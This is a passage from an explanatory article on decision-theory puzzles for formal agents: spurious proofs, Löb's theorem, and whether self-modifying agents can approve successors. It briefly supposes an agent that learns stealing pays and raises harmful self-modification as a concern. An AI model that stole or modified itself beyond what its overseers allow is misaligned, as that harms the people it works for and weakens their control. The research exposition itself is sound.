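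PA can even prove that action 1 yields 0, by the following argument. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then PA proves "agent() = 1 → world() = 10", and by line 2 PA also proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so the world returns 0.

This conclusion isn't vacuous in the way S is. PA can't prove that the agent doesn't take action 1, since by line 1 such a proof would again establish PA's consistency. So we can't expose the conclusion by comparing the conditional with the shortest refutation of its premise. The post argues that we should still trust the intuition that action 1 would not really have yielded 0.

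Playing chicken doesn't solve this problem. If the agent first checks for a proof that it won't take action 1, then an inconsistent PA would again make it take action 1. PA can prove that if the agent takes action 1, then PA is inconsistent, and therefore that action 1 yields 0. So the agent takes action 2. The chicken rule ensures that PA can't rule out either action, but the agent may still evaluate an action only under the assumption that PA is inconsistent.

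### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent that calculates expected payoffs has a related problem. To evaluate taking $10, it needs the probability of each payoff given that it takes $10. If it is certain that it will take $5, calculating that probability requires dividing 0 by 0.

Real agents are never certain what they will do, since their hardware might fail, for example, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that their expectations about unlikely actions can still be unreasonable. They imagine an agent that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because it would then be malfunctioning. If it turns left for that reason, it has learned nothing about what is on the right. Uncertainty about the situation doesn't remove spurious proofs either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can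 still make the usual mistake when it reasons about that case.

The agent could instead occasionally try each action at random and learn from the results. This works in many cases, as long as the agent can't predict when it is about to experiment. But a random action may have different consequences from the same action taken as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that applies to be a security guard and is interviewed by someone who can read its source code. The interviewer may overlook a rare, random theft, but wouldn't hire an agent that steals on purpose. An agent that learned from its random thefts would wrongly conclude that it does better by stealing.

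People don't seem to have this trouble. Someone who is sure of taking the $10 may think they would take the $5 only if they were blind, but this absurd thought is harmless because they still take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making involves something here that we don't yet understand.

### Why an agent can't approve a successor like itself

An agent may be able to build another agent or rewrite its own code. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked when an agent would approve a successor very similar to itself, with similar goals. They called agents that do "tiling" because the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

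Suppose the agent has a goal G and acts only when PA proves that the action will achieve G. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule. The successor is useful because it will work out things the agent hasn't, so the agent can't predict exactly what it will do. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, call this requirement the Vingean Principle. The agent must therefore approve the successor by general reasoning about its design:

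1. The successor takes an action b only if PA proves "if the successor does b, then G". This follows from the successor's code.
2. So if the successor does b, the sentence "if the successor does b, then G" is provable.
3. Therefore, if the successor does b, then G.

The step from line 2 to line 3 uses □P → P, where P is "if the successor does b, then G". By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only if it proves P. The agent would therefore have to prove in advance, for each action the successor might take, that the action achieves G, and it could then do the successor's work itself.

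An agent that simply continues to exist has the same problem, because its later self is also a successor. The theorem doesn't imply that the successor would do anything wrong. Both agents use a sound system, so everything the successor proves is true, but the agent can't prove this.

### Successors that get weaker

The agent could approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₁ be PA together with every sentence of the form "if PA proves P, then P". An agent that uses T₁ can take the step from line 2 to line 3 for a successor that uses PA. Similarly, T₂ adds to T₁ every sentence of the form "if T₁ proves P, then P", and so on.

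| System the agent uses | Strongest successor in the series it can approve |
|---|---|
| T₃ | One that uses T₂ |
| T₂ | One that uses T₁ |
| T₁ | One that uses PA |
| PA | None |

An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can have at most 100 generations of such successors, each weaker than the one before. An agent could instead start with a system that combines all of the Tₙ, but its first successor would have to use some particular Tₙ, and at most n more generations could follow. Ideally, later versions of a self-improving system would be able to prove more than earlier ones, but these successors can prove less.

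The designers believe that PA is sound, and they could give the agent this belief as an extra assumption. But the agent would then in effect be using T₁, and it could not approve successors that share the assumption.

### Ways round the obstacle

Parametric polymorphism, one of the proposals, hides the countdown by adding to PA a symbol κ for a natural number that no axiom specifies. If the system proves a statement about κ, and κ is greater than 0, an agent may conclude that the statement holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. All the agents use the same axioms. The system is sound for every value of κ, because the new axioms have no effect when κ is 0, and soundness at each larger value depends only on soundness at the value before it.

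A reply in the discussion of *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* argues that the chain doesn't have to end with an agent discovering that κ is too small, because an agent of this type never discovers anything about κ and can always approve another like it. But it reaches conclusions about a successor only under conditions such as "κ is greater than 0", which it can never prove because the axioms also allow κ to be 0. Its designers therefore have to let it act on conditional conclusions.

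In another approach, Fallenstein and Soares showed in 2014 that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors if the agents can prove that their environment has some basic favourable properties. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) recounts this result and shows that causal graphs with a particular structure are one such environment. The agents in the report are "meliorizers", which act only when they can prove that they will improve on some fallback plan. They don't look for the best plan overall, and the result doesn't cover environments without the required properties.

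The designers could also restrict what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes letting the successor think but not act. The first agent then only has to accept particular judgements as the successor makes them, rather than affirm in advance that all of them will be correct. The paper handles this by adding a predicate for "assertible" to the formal system. For an agent that modifies itself, the restriction could mean that it may rewrite only certain parts of its code. This approach rules out a fully independent successor.

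*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. Standard logics of knowledge include □P → P for every P, with □ now meaning "the agent knows", because nobody can know something false. Some standard logics of belief include ¬□⊥, meaning that the agent doesn't believe a contradiction. Both kinds of logic also satisfy the derivability conditions, so if we add self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem applies and makes them inconsistent. In a logic of knowledge, for example, every sentence P becomes provable. The paper concludes that these logics, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science, are unsuitable for agents that reason about themselves. It offers two replacements that avoid the theorem. A logic that keeps both □P → P and self-reference must drop at least one of the derivability conditions, and so loses some inference that an ideal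 reasoner would be expected to make.

### Trust without proof

Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle to trust doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, since high probability doesn't satisfy the second derivability condition. Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong gave no positive result establishing trust, and they sketch some.

An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) may have the option of modifying itself. In one version of UDT, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, meaning its response to every possible observation. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it. If the payoff depends only on how the agent behaves, and not on whether it got there by self-modification, the two policies have the same expected payoff, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

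Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. The agent makes a single decision that covers everything, so it never has to trust a later decision. In the other version, the agent chooses each response separately and may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes it will probably press red on the other occasion, it does better to press red now.

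To prove that this agent doesn't prefer to modify itself, the researchers first assume that such failures never occur. They call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption", since it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good. They then look for weaker assumptions under which the agent would reason more realistically about its later decisions. All of these results are preliminary sketches. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, which invites others to help find such results, self-trust is the main difficulty in preventing harmful self-modification.

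*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a kind of reasoning between proof and ordinary probability. A heuristic estimator takes in arguments about a quantity and gives a best guess, which later arguments can overturn. Suppose it receives an argument that there is another argument showing the quantity to be large. An estimator that trusted itself would raise its estimate without seeing the second argument. Löb's theorem blocks the corresponding step in a proof system, from □P to P. The paper describes it as plausible that an estimator could take this step, since Löb's theorem and similar obstructions don't seem to apply, but doesn't prove it. An agent that relied on such an estimator to approve its successor would have a revisable estimate that the successor was safe, rather than the proof Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked for.
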